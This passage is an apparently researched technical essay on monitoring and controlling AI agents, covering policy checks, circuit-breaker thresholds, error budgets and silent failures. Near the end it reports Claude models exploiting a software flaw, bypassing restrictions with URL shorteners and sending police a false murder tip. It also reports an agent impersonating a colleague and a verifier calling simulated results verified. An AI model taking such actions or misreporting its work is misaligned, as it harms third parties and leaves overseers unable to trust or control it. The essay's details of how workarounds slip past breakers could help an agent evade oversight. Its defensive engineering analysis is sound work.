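The comparison agent was prompted to perform only safe, read-only operations, and it let through 12 of the 45 harmful requests (26.67 per cent). The other agent worked under fixed rules that allowed it to read from databases and one folder, and it let through none. Both accepted all 15 legitimate requests. *Agent Control Plane* (2025), which describes an earlier package from Siddique's repository, reports identical figures, so the result seems to predate the toolkit.

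The comparison agent was probably not a language model. Microsoft writes that it "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt", and reports an average response time of 0.02 ms. Microsoft estimates that a real model needs at least ten thousand times as long. It also states that the agent caught about 80 per cent of direct requests and 30 per cent of attempts to override its instructions. Those rates imply 13 or 14 failures in those two groups alone, more than the 12 reported for all three harmful groups. Whoever wrote the simulation largely determined how often it would fail, so the figure of 26.67 per cent is very weak evidence of how often current models break rules in their prompts.

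The zero is easier to believe, but it nearly follows from the design. The legitimate requests were all reads, and the fixed rules permitted only reads. A real advantage of fixed rules is that a program using them can refuse a request to delete a table however persuasive the wording, because it never has to interpret the wording. The test would have been harder if some legitimate requests had involved changing data, since the rules would then have had to separate good changes from bad ones.

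Microsoft does not mention rings or trust scores in its description of the test. The harmful prompts were requests made directly to the agent, whereas an attacker might hide instructions in a log file. The test did not cover harmful combinations of permitted actions, or programs that bypass the check. The prompts were also not a random sample of real attacks. Even if they had been, zero failures in 45 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 7 per cent, by the 3/n rule.

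### When the checker itself fails

A check can crash, time out or lose its connection to the data it needs. A system fails closed if it then refuses the action, and fails open if it lets the action proceed. The toolkit fails closed when an error occurs while evaluating a policy. Microsoft says the newer Agent Control Specification also covers failures in collecting evidence and processing the decision. Neither protects a team that has forgotten to load its policies, because that doesn't cause an error.

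Failing open would give an attacker a reason to overload the checker, and would remove protection when something had already gone wrong. But if the gateway fails closed and every agent at the shop sends its calls through it, an outage stops them all. A gateway that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. An outage could easily come at a bad time, since a fault in the shop's network might take down both the checkout page and the gateway that the operations agent needs to repair the page.

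Each additional control that must agree makes it more likely that a failure will block the agent's actions. In Tallam's design, an action goes ahead only if every control that applies to it confirms the decision. If an action needs the decision-making component and all four controls, and each works 99.9 per cent of the time and fails independently of the others, the chain works 99.5 per cent of the time, which means about three and a half hours of refusals a month. A library in the agent's process is less exposed to this problem, because it usually stops only when the agent does.

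If a second gateway failed independently of the first, both would be down at the same time for less than three seconds a month. But they would probably share the same policy file, and a mistake in that file could stop both at once.

The shop could also let a few reads continue during an outage, such as checking whether the web server is running. The shop would have to choose these reads one by one, because ring 3 also includes reading the configuration files that contain the payment key. For everything else, it needs a person who can log in and make the repair without the agent.

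## How a circuit breaker counts failures and decides to trip

Unlike a ring check, which evaluates one action at a time, a circuit breaker responds to a pattern of failures. A team therefore has to decide how many failures, and how close together, should cut an agent off. We assume for now that the software has already labelled each call a success or a failure.

### Three counting rules

The simplest rule trips the breaker after a fixed number of failures in a row. Agentic, an Elixir library for agents, blocks a tool after it fails three consecutive times, and any success resets the count to zero.

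A second rule adds one to a counter for each failure and subtracts one for each success, without going below zero. Microsoft's toolkit uses this rule, with a threshold of 5. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), the draft specification for its breakers, describes the threshold as a number of "consecutive failures", but under its rules for recording outcomes, a success lowers the count by only one.

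Suppose the online shop's operations agent has four failed calls, one success and then two more failures. In the toolkit, the count goes up to 4, down to 3 and up to 5, and the breaker trips on the seventh call. A developer who relied on the word "consecutive" would expect the success to reset the count to 0, so that the count would be only 2 after the seventh call and the agent would still be running.

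The third rule uses the share of failures within a sliding window of recent calls. The Java library Resilience4j lets a team define this window as the last N calls or the calls from the last N seconds, according to its *CircuitBreaker* documentation. By default, the breaker trips when at least 50 per cent of the calls in the window have failed.

### The expected number of calls before a trip

Suppose each call fails with probability p, independently of the others. For the consecutive rule, let Eⱼ be the average number of calls it takes to get j failures in a row. The agent first needs Eⱼ₋₁ calls to reach j − 1 failures, and then makes one more call. With probability p that call fails and completes the run. Otherwise the count returns to zero and the whole wait begins again. This gives

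Eⱼ = Eⱼ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eⱼ, or Eⱼ = (Eⱼ₋₁ + 1)/p.

If each call fails independently with probability p, the average number of calls until k failures in a row is 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ, which equals (p⁻ᵏ − 1)/(1 − p).

For the toolkit's counter, let Dᵢ be the average number of calls it takes to raise the count from i to i + 1. At zero, a success leaves the count where it is, so D₀ = 1/p. At any higher count, a success lowers it to i − 1, and the counter has to climb back to i before it can reach i + 1:

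Dᵢ = 1 + (1 − p)(Dᵢ₋₁ + Dᵢ), or Dᵢ = 1/p + ((1 − p)/p)Dᵢ₋₁.

The average wait for a threshold of 5 is D₀ + D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄. If half of all calls fail, the five steps take 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 calls, for a total of 30.

| Share of calls that fail | Five failures in a row | The toolkit's counter, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,368,420 calls | 2,904,060 calls |
| 10% | 111,110 | 83,030 |
| 20% | 3,905 | 2,265 |
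| 30% | 586 | 286 |
| 50% | 62 | 30 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 |

Both rules trip the breaker within a few calls of a collapse, but they respond slowly to moderate deterioration. If the shop's agent goes from failing one call in ten to failing three in ten, the toolkit's breaker takes 286 more calls on average to trip.

Real agents' failure rates span almost the whole table. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, recorded four failed calls out of 1,170 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, five independent failures in a row would take about two trillion calls. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) found tool errors in 89 per cent of tests with a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, and in none with GPT-4.1. An agent that failed 89 per cent of its calls would trip the toolkit's counter after about six calls.

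### Why partial failures take so long to detect

The toolkit's counter is a simple version of CUSUM, a statistical method for detecting a change in a process. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies CUSUM to text from language models. It keeps a running total that rises when a piece of text looks invented, falls when it looks faithful to the source, and never goes below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

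In the version that detects changes fastest, the size of each step depends on how strongly the call's result suggests a change. If a healthy agent fails a share p₀ of its calls and a faulty one fails a share p₁, a failure adds ln(p₁/p₀) to the total and a success adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative. The two steps are the same size only when p₁ = 1 − p₀. The toolkit's equal steps therefore suit an agent whose failure rate rises from 10 to 90 per cent. They work badly for a rise from 10 to 30 per cent, because successes lower the count more than failures raise it when fewer than half of the calls fail.

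For a rise in the failure rate from 10 to 50 per cent, the formula gives steps of about +1.61 for a failure and −0.59 for a success, so a failure should count nearly three times as much as a success. A team could approximate this ratio by adding one for each failure and subtracting a third for each success, keeping the threshold at 5. At 30 per cent failures, the breaker would then trip after 47 calls on average instead of 286, and at 50 per cent after 15 instead of 30. It would also trip more often on a healthy agent that fails 10 per cent of its calls, about once every 11,670 calls instead of every 83,030. That seems worthwhile for most agents, but Microsoft's specification fixes the subtraction at one, so a team would have to write its own counter.

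### Why a window needs a minimum number of calls

A sliding window can detect moderate deterioration too, but it needs enough calls. Suppose a healthy agent fails 10 per cent of its calls and the breaker trips at 50 per cent. In a window of four calls, two failures are enough. The chance of at least two is

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.052,

or about 5 per cent. In a window of twenty calls, the breaker needs ten failures, and the chance falls to about 7 in a million.

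The breaker checks the window again after every call, so a healthy agent would trip it about once every 47 calls with a four-call window, but only once in hundreds of thousands of calls with a twenty-call window.

Libraries therefore let a team set a minimum number of calls before the share of failures can trip the breaker. In a Resilience4j example with a minimum of ten, nine failures out of nine calls do not trip it. The library's default minimum is 100. The *Circuit Breaker* page for the Scala library Ox shows a sample configuration with a minimum of 20 calls and a window of 100.

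A minimum of 100 calls makes sense for a web service that handles thousands of requests a minute, but an agent may make only a few calls per task. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built in three different ways while deliberately breaking their tools. The three types averaged 8.3, 2.5 and 1.9 tool calls per task, so making 100 calls would take them about 12 to 53 tasks.

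A long window also responds slowly once it is full. Suppose an agent has been failing 10 per cent of its calls and then begins to fail all of them. Each new failure replaces one old result, so a 100-call window takes about 45 failed calls to reach a 50 per cent failure rate. The toolkit's counter would trip after at most five failed calls.

A long window lets a team lower the threshold without causing many false trips. With 100 calls and a threshold of 25 per cent, a healthy agent that fails on 10 per cent of calls exceeds the threshold in about 13 windows in a million. An agent that fails on 30 per cent exceeds it in 89 per cent of windows. A breaker could sensibly use both methods, with a short run of failures to catch a collapse and a long window to catch a partial fault.

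Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a similar combination in *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*. Its example thresholds are a 50 per cent error rate over 60 seconds and five consecutive timeouts. AWS says the right values depend on how reliable each outside service is, but it doesn't mention a minimum number of calls.

The omission hardly matters for a payment service that hundreds of agents use, because 60 seconds may contain thousands of calls. But if the shop's agent makes one call every 15 seconds, its window contains only four. With a background failure rate of 10 per cent, the breaker would trip about every 12 minutes. If a minute contained only one call and it failed, the error rate would be 100 per cent.

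The same problem affects the breaker in mosiddi's article, which restricts an agent when less than 99 per cent of its actions comply with policy. In any window of fewer than 100 actions, a single violation lowers the share below 99 per cent. A team that wants to tolerate an occasional violation needs a window of several hundred actions.

### What to attach a breaker to

AWS recommends one breaker for each outside service, with its state stored where every agent can read it. Agentic has one per tool, and Microsoft has one per agent. This choice determines which failures are counted together.

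An agent's own breaker can miss a broken tool. Suppose the shop's backup tool has stopped working, and the agent alternates between trying it and reading the logs. Half its calls fail, but each successful read returns the toolkit's failure count from 1 to 0, so the breaker never trips. A breaker on the backup tool would trip after three or five attempts, depending on its threshold.

Agents often switch tools after a failure. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, agents called a different tool after 57 per cent of failures, retried the same one after 21 per cent, and made no more calls after the other 22 per cent.

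A breaker on each tool has the opposite weakness. If an agent misunderstands its task and sends bad arguments to ten tools, each tool's breaker records one failure and none trips, while the agent's own breaker would trip after the fifth failure.

It also matters whether agents share a tool's breaker. Suppose twenty agents use the same mail server and it goes down. If each agent has its own breaker with a threshold of 5, they make 100 failed calls before the last breaker trips. A shared breaker with the same threshold trips after five. But one agent that keeps sending malformed emails could trip the shared breaker and stop the other nineteen from sending anything.

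A single count of all a fleet's calls hides one bad agent. If one of twenty equally busy agents fails on every call and the others never fail, only 5 per cent of the fleet's calls fail. If those failures arrived at random, the toolkit's counter would take nearly three million calls to trip, according to the table above, while a counter for the bad agent alone would trip after five calls.

A per-task breaker resets its failure count when each task begins. This prevents one corrupted order from stopping work on the next, but an agent that makes two or three calls per task can never reach a threshold of 5, so it could fail every task without tripping a breaker. A count of failed tasks would catch this.

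In Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial for the toolkit, the breaker counts failed tasks. The sample code puts it around the function that runs an entire task, so at eight tool calls per task, five failed tasks could involve 40 calls. One example uses a threshold of 3, and others use 5.

The tutorial's longest example also contains a likely mistake. When an agent exceeds its spending limit, the code records one failure, with a comment that this will trip the breaker. The threshold is 5, so a single failure trips the breaker only if the count is already at 4.

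The best arrangement for the shop is probably a shared breaker on each outside service and a separate breaker on each agent. While a service's breaker is open, failures to reach that service should not count against the agents. Otherwise an outage at the mail server would trip every agent's breaker and stop agents that were working properly.

### Failures that come in runs

One failure by an agent usually makes another more likely, but the table of waiting times assumes that it doesn't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects several pieces of evidence for this link. In one earlier study, a coding agent's attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent after a failed edit. In another, an unusual tool call raised the chance of the next call being unusual by 22.7 percentage points, after the researchers controlled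 for the model and the task.

Some of this may reflect hard tasks, which produce more failures at every step. But Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which inserting errors into a model's earlier outputs made its later answers less accurate, which suggests that errors themselves cause further errors.

Broken tools also produce runs of failures, because an agent that retries one will fail again almost every time. Iannillo and colleagues classified failure reports from 1,774 public projects that provide tools for agents. Of the failures they used for their tests, 91.3 per cent were permanent, meaning that the tool would keep failing until someone fixed it. The true share is probably lower, since people are more likely to report a fault that persists.

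Automatic retries can make one fault count as several failures. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit that retries a failed tool up to three times. A single request to a broken tool can then add four failures in a row if the breaker counts every attempt, but only one if it counts just the final result. Four failures in a row are enough to trip a breaker with a threshold of 3.

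A breaker trips much sooner when failures come in runs. Suppose an agent still fails 10 per cent of its calls overall, but the chance of failure is one in two after a failure and one in 18 after a success. The agent then takes 318 calls on average to reach five failures in a row, instead of 111,110. The toolkit's counter trips after an average of 293 calls instead of 83,030.

Tripping on a run of failures is useful when the run comes from a fault that someone should fix, but it is a nuisance when the run comes from ordinary work, such as a coding agent running tests that it expects to fail until it finishes a repair. A team cannot work out its false trip rate from the average failure rate alone, so it has to replay real sequences of calls through the counter.

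### The costs of false trips and delay

A breaker that trips too readily stops agents that would have recovered. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined 330 office software tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted through a command line. The agent completed 73.6 per cent of them, and the rate of tool errors was about the same in successful and failed tasks. If a breaker based on error rates had stopped both kinds of task equally often, nearly three-quarters of those it stopped would otherwise have succeeded.

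*StateMirror* (2026) counted "hallucinated" tool calls in 4,398 runs by coding agents. These calls rest on false assumptions about the agent's environment, such as the contents of a folder. Among runs with at least one such call, successful runs averaged 3.1 and failed runs 5.3, a modest difference. A limit of three per run would therefore stop many successful runs.

Even a brief interruption can do harm. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) tested a system that prompts a coding agent to reconsider after an error. In one case, a testing program was missing, and the agent installed it when it wasn't prompted. When prompted, it first tried to write its own substitute and installed the program only after more failures. The paper concludes that a trigger should take into account whether an error has recurred and whether the agent is already repairing it.

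Waiting too long to trip also causes problems. In 48.6 per cent of failed runs in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), the agent kept making calls after an error without recovering. Iannillo and colleagues found 38 runs, out of 450 with faulty tools, in which an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row. The longest chain had 12 retries, in a run that used 47,761 tokens (units of text a model processes). In a small test in Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a circuit breaker ended a loop at step 10 in all five runs, compared with step 30 without the breaker.

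### Choosing a threshold

A small change in the threshold can matter a lot. Itkin's analysis shows that in CUSUM, the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only linearly. For the toolkit's counter, raising the threshold by one makes false trips about (1 − p)/p times rarer, where p is the failure rate. If 10 per cent of calls fail, false trips become about nine times rarer. If the agent's failure rate later rises to 80 per cent, the higher threshold delays the trip by only about 1.7 calls.

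Suppose a false trip costs the shop $50 in staff time, and the agent's failure rate jumps from 10 to 80 per cent once in every 10,000 calls. The table compares the total cost for two kinds of agent. Each call between the jump and the trip wastes $2 for the first agent and costs $50 for the second, which sends emails to customers.

| Threshold | False trips per 10,000 calls | Calls from collapse to trip | Total cost at $2 per call | Total cost at $50 per call |
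|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.8 | 4.5 | $499 | $713 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 6.1 | $66 | $360 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 7.8 | $22 | $395 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 9.4 | $20 | $473 |

The best threshold is 6 for the cheaper agent and 4 for the expensive one, so a 25-fold difference in the cost of delay changes it by only two. Microsoft's default of 5 is close to the best in both cases. Doubling the background failure rate to 20 per cent has an equally large effect, raising the best threshold for the cheaper agent from 6 to 8. A team should therefore measure how often its healthy agents fail before it considers costs.

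Even the expensive agent makes about six calls before the breaker trips. If a single bad call could do serious damage, no counting rule is fast enough, and the shop needs a hard gate on that action.

False trips also increase with the number of agents. At one false trip per 83,030 calls, a company with 100 agents that each make 1,000 calls a day would average more than one false trip a day.

The calculation assumes independent failures, so a team with real data should use that instead. Dubey sets the threshold from healthy runs by recording the highest alarm score in each and picking a value that only a chosen share of the runs, such as 5 per cent, exceeds. The shop could do the same by replaying successful tasks through the toolkit's counter and recording the highest count in each. It would need at least a few hundred tasks, because with only twenty, a single unusual one would largely determine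 the threshold.

A threshold chosen this way may work only for the agent it came from. When Dubey set a threshold on one model and applied it to another with the same tasks and tools, 75 per cent of healthy runs set off a false alarm. Dubey's monitor measures many features of an agent's behaviour, and a plain count of failures may well transfer better. But a team that changes its agent's model should replay healthy runs from the new model before relying on the old threshold.

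*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a threshold that adjusts itself to keep false alarms at a chosen rate. Its update formula, as printed, seems to have the wrong sign, since it raises the threshold after every step without an alarm and lowers it after an alarm. A corrected version would save manual work, but if an agent deteriorated slowly, the threshold could rise along with its failures, and the breaker would gradually treat the faulty agent as normal.

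## Which signals should trip a breaker

Microsoft's circuit breaker counts failures but leaves developers to decide what counts as one. A separate part of the toolkit, the behaviour monitor, also counts refused actions and bursts of calls, and it quarantines an agent that reaches a limit. Two of Microsoft's draft specifications give these defaults:

| Signal | Default | What it may reveal | What it misses |
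|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | 20 failed calls in a row | A broken tool, or an agent sending bad arguments | Harmful calls that succeed |
| Refused actions | 10 refusals | An agent pushing against its permissions | Harm that the rules permit |
| Bursts | More than 100 calls in 60 seconds | A runaway loop or bulk copying | One bad call |
| Spending | Target of $0.50 per task, averaged over 24 hours | Loops and oversized jobs | Cheap mistakes |

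A breaker could also trip when an agent makes no progress or departs from its usual behaviour, but both signals are harder to reduce to one number.

### Tool errors

A tool error can be the fault of the tool, the network or the agent. A timeout usually points to the service, while a malformed argument points to the agent. An agent's own breaker should ideally count only the errors the agent caused, but error messages often no longer identify the cause by the time they reach the breaker.

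*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system whose evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which normally indicates a faulty server. The digest failed because the breaker on the main model provider had opened, the system had switched to a backup provider, and daytime jobs had already used up the backup's free quota. Three programs passed the error along, and each dropped part of the explanation. A breaker that relied on the final message would have misclassified the exhausted quota as a server fault.

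The behaviour monitor's limit of 20 failures in a row is lenient. Any success resets the count, so an agent that fails half its calls at random would take about two million calls on average to reach the limit. The toolkit's breaker trips at a count of 5, so the higher limit matters mainly to teams that run the monitor without the breaker.

### Refused actions

A refusal is more direct evidence about the agent, because it shows what the agent tried to do. One refusal may follow from an honest mistake, since an agent seldom knows every rule in advance. Several in quick succession suggest that the agent is looking for a way around a rule, or that the rule doesn't fit the job.

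The toolkit's limit of 10 refusals has no time window, and successful calls don't reduce the count. If the online shop's operations agent is refused once a week, the monitor quarantines it in the tenth week, just as it would quarantine an agent refused ten times in a minute.

Microsoft's draft for breakers, by contrast, ranks a policy violation as P1, the most serious of four incident levels, and its response to a P1 incident includes tripping the breaker. If the host program reports every refusal as a violation, the first refusal could stop the agent, well before it reaches the limit of 10.

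Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a rule that distinguishes runs of refusals from scattered ones. It used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that users grew tired of approving requests and stopped reading them carefully. In auto mode, launched in March 2026, a second model checks actions instead. Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that this model blocks actions that go beyond the task, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile content.

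When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude tries another approach. According to Intelligibberish's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the system goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. The first limit catches an agent that keeps trying to get past a refusal, and the second catches one that mixes forbidden attempts with ordinary work.

BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that in Anthropic's tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real requests. If such mistakes were independent, a run of three wrong blocks would begin at about one action in 16 million, so three blocks in a row are almost certainly not due to chance. Twenty blocks in total are weaker evidence, because a harmless agent would be wrongly blocked that many times in about 5,000 checked actions.

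A breaker that tripped on the first refusal would be far too sensitive for this kind of work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one company's team found at least one refusal in roughly 10 per cent of its sessions.

Returning control to the user helps only if the user looks closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of plans. The low rejection rate for individual requests doesn't prove carelessness, because most of them are presumably harmless. Still, a user who has to approve commands again should see why, including a list of the blocked actions.

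### Bursts, spending and stalled work

A burst of calls is easy to measure, whether or not the calls succeed. But an agent that waits for its model between calls may be too slow to set off the toolkit's alarm. If each model response takes two seconds and requests one tool, the agent makes at most 30 calls a minute. The limit of 100 mainly catches agents with fast models or several tools running at once, and some of those will be doing legitimate work within the toolkit's own rate limits.

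Tracking spending catches slower loops, because every round costs money even when no tool returns an error. But Microsoft's target of $0.50 is a daily average, which can hide a single runaway task. If the shop's agent completes 199 tasks at $0.30 each and spends $20 on a loop, the average is still only about $0.40. A cap of $2 on each task would stop the loop at a tenth of that cost.

The draft also leaves cost off its list of measures where lower is better. Its general rule is that a value at or above the target is good, so a developer who applied that rule to cost would count a $5 task as a success.

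Neither measure would quickly stop an agent that is just waiting. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run had 98 agent actions in 22 minutes, or between four and five a minute, which is far too slow to count as a burst.

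A stall rule would have ended this run. It might stop an agent that has made the same call with the same result five times, or has gone twenty steps without completing any part of its task. Progress is hard to define, since an agent that checks every minute whether a long backup has finished also repeats itself. A team could exempt such checks if the agent states in advance what it is waiting for and when it will give up.

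### Error budgets and burn rate

An error budget lets a team judge failures against a target instead of a fixed count. If the shop wants its agent to complete 99.5 per cent of tasks over 30 days, the budget is the remaining 0.5 per cent, or 50 failures in 10,000 tasks. The burn rate shows how fast the agent is using the budget:

burn rate = share of tasks that fail ÷ share that may fail

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on site reliability engineering, explains how to turn reliability targets into alerts that reach an engineer before a service has used too much of its error budget, which is the number of failures the target allows. The burn rate is the observed failure rate divided by the allowed failure rate. If the target allows 0.5% of tasks to fail over 30 days and 5 of the last 100 tasks failed, the burn rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.005 = 10. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days, so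 at 10 it lasts three.

Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* follows Google's advice to check two time windows at once. For a 99.9 per cent target over 30 days, one of its alerts uses a burn rate threshold of 14.4, with one window of an hour and another of five minutes. An hour at that rate uses 2 per cent of the 30-day error budget. The long window prevents a few stray failures from causing an alert, and the short one lets the alert end soon after the problem does.

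#### Two errors in Microsoft's draft

Microsoft's draft calculates the burn rate differently. It first divides the budget by the number of seconds in the 30-day window:

0.005 ÷ 2,592,000 ≈ 0.00000000193

It then divides the share of failures by this tiny number. In the draft's example, 5 failures in 100 tasks gives about 26 million instead of 10. Every result is 2,592,000 times too large because the calculation divides a share of tasks by a share of tasks per second.

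The draft's default alerts fire at burn rates of 2 and 10. Because the draft stores at most 100,000 events, a single failure gives a burn rate of at least 5,184. Any failure in the past day would therefore set off both alerts, and the burn rate would no longer distinguish a minor problem from a collapse.

The draft also miscalculates when the budget has run out. It adds 1 for every failure and compares the total with 0.005, so the first failure always exhausts the budget. This gives the right result in the draft's example, where one task in ten has failed, far above 0.5 per cent, but one failure in a million tasks would give the same result. The total doesn't fall when old failures leave the record, so the budget stays exhausted unless someone resets it.

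By default, running out of budget only sends an alert. A team can make it trip the breaker instead, as the draft's incident rules recommend, but one failed task could then stop the agent. A target of 100 per cent, the default for policy compliance, leaves a budget of zero, which the draft treats as exhausted before the agent has done anything.

A team can test for the first error by recording 95 successes and 5 failures against a 99.5 per cent target and checking that the burn rate is 10. To test for the second, it can record 999 successes and one failure and check that most of the budget is unspent.

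#### Targets that suit agents

Even with correct arithmetic, thresholds designed for web services may not suit agents. The agent in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* completed 73.6 per cent of its tasks. With a 99.5 per cent target, its normal burn rate would be about 53, so the alerts would fire continuously.

A more realistic target of 75 per cent creates the opposite problem, because an alert set at a burn rate of 10 or 14.4 could never go off. The budget is then 25 per cent, so even an agent that fails every task has a burn rate of only 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. With a target this low, a team should set the threshold as a failure rate, such as 50 per cent, and use the budget for slower decisions, such as whether to release a new version.

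### Harmful actions that return no error

All these measures work best when something goes visibly wrong. A tool reports an error when it can't do what the agent asked, but many harmful actions succeed without an error.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) contains several examples. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used URL shorteners to get around limits in the web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

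In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was told to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about a murder, the model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

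The model sent the tip on 18 July. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in the week of the October report. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

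The signals discussed so far would probably all have missed the tip. The website accepted the form, so there was no tool error, and the instructions gave a checker no clear reason to refuse. One submission is not a burst and costs almost nothing. The agent wasn't stalled either, because it completed the task it had set itself. A hard gate requiring approval for any form sent to an outside website would have caught the tip, but it would also have interrupted harmless searches.

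Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A breaker can miss a workaround that succeeds. If a direct request for a page fails and the same request through a URL shortener succeeds, the toolkit's breaker subtracts the success from its count and the behaviour monitor resets its run of failures to zero, as if the agent had recovered. A better rule would flag an agent that reaches a blocked destination by another route, but the software would have to detect that both requests lead to the same place.

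Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Silent failures in a working system

Wu's study shows how long failures without a usable error can last. The system had run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and eight model providers. It had circuit breakers, 4,286 automated tests and 827 configuration checks. Wu examined every incident from 9 April to 2 June that had a full written analysis and in which the system failed while all its automated indicators stayed normal.

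There were 22 such incidents, with at least 28 cases in which an error signal existed but never reached a person in a usable form. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the system's output discovered about 70 per cent of them, often because a message looked odd or hadn't arrived.

In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a file the system reserved for a special purpose. The file contained an instruction to answer with a short status code if nothing needed attention, and another program removed that code before delivery. The user received no replies, but every component was working as designed, so a breaker that counted errors would not have tripped.

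In another incident, a bug put the text of an HTTP 400 error into a store of research notes. A language model meant to find themes in the notes wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", because the model turns an error into believable output. It is especially hard for a breaker to detect, since the job finishes on time with a well-written result.

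Wu also examined whether the configuration checks in place before each of 15 incidents could have prevented it. They could not have fully prevented any of the incidents, though they would have given partial warning of two. For 13 of the 15, checks added afterwards would block at least half of failures of the same class. The checks were good at catching known problems, but 12 of the 15 incidents involved something that no existing check covered.

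For months, 67 checks passed only because a mismatch in field names made them run empty code. Wu discovered this by deliberately creating a fault that a new check should have caught. Teams should test breakers the same way, since a breaker that has never tripped may be disconnected rather than protecting a healthy agent. Microsoft's draft supports experiments that inject errors, delays and simulated attacks.

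The study covers one person's system, and Wu selected only silent incidents. It therefore cannot show what share of all failures are silent, or how many faults the tests caught before they became incidents. Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude and had no independent reviewers. The study also omits failures that nobody has noticed yet, so some failures may stay silent for more than 60 days.

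### Evidence that agents ignored

In the other study, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems for signs that something had gone wrong. The runs came from two public collections and mostly involved research questions and programming tasks. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, including where the first relevant mistake occurred, what evidence contradicted it and how the agents responded.

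The typical mistake came 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72 per cent), something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

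An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs. None of the responses fully removed the mistaken belief or other faulty state, though four removed part of it. The agents usually retried or changed the plan but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and the same loop returned in another form.

The study also estimated which controls could have reached each mistake:

| Control | Runs it could have reached (of 95) |
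|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 64 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 |
| A stall or termination rule | 38 |

By this estimate, a breaker that trips on lack of progress could help in 40 per cent of the runs. An independent judge could help in many more, but it is slower and makes its own mistakes. These are judgements based on written records, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the controls in place.

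All 95 runs had failed, so the study cannot show how often a stall rule would stop a run that was about to succeed. The annotations also came from a language model, with no measure of how well it agreed with human readers. No run in the sample had an external impact, such as sending a real form or deleting a customer's data, so the figures cover unfinished or wrong work, not serious harm.

Independently of the annotations, a text search of 58 runs from one system found that a model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the host program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A breaker that treated any final answer as a success would have counted those 25 runs as successes. The host program should report such a crash as a failure, whatever text it prints afterward.

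### Departure from usual behaviour

Unusual behaviour can be a warning even when every call succeeds. If the shop's agent normally reads logs and edits three configuration files, a request for the entire customer list deserves attention even if the policy allows it.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a group of agents as a graph in which each agent or tool is a node and each message or tool call is an edge. Before the agents start, the system maps the connections their design allows. It then records the connections they use and looks for problems in individual agents, single messages and longer paths. A path can reveal an attack that passes through several agents, each doing something that looks reasonable alone. A language model examines the graph and can raise an alert or intervene.

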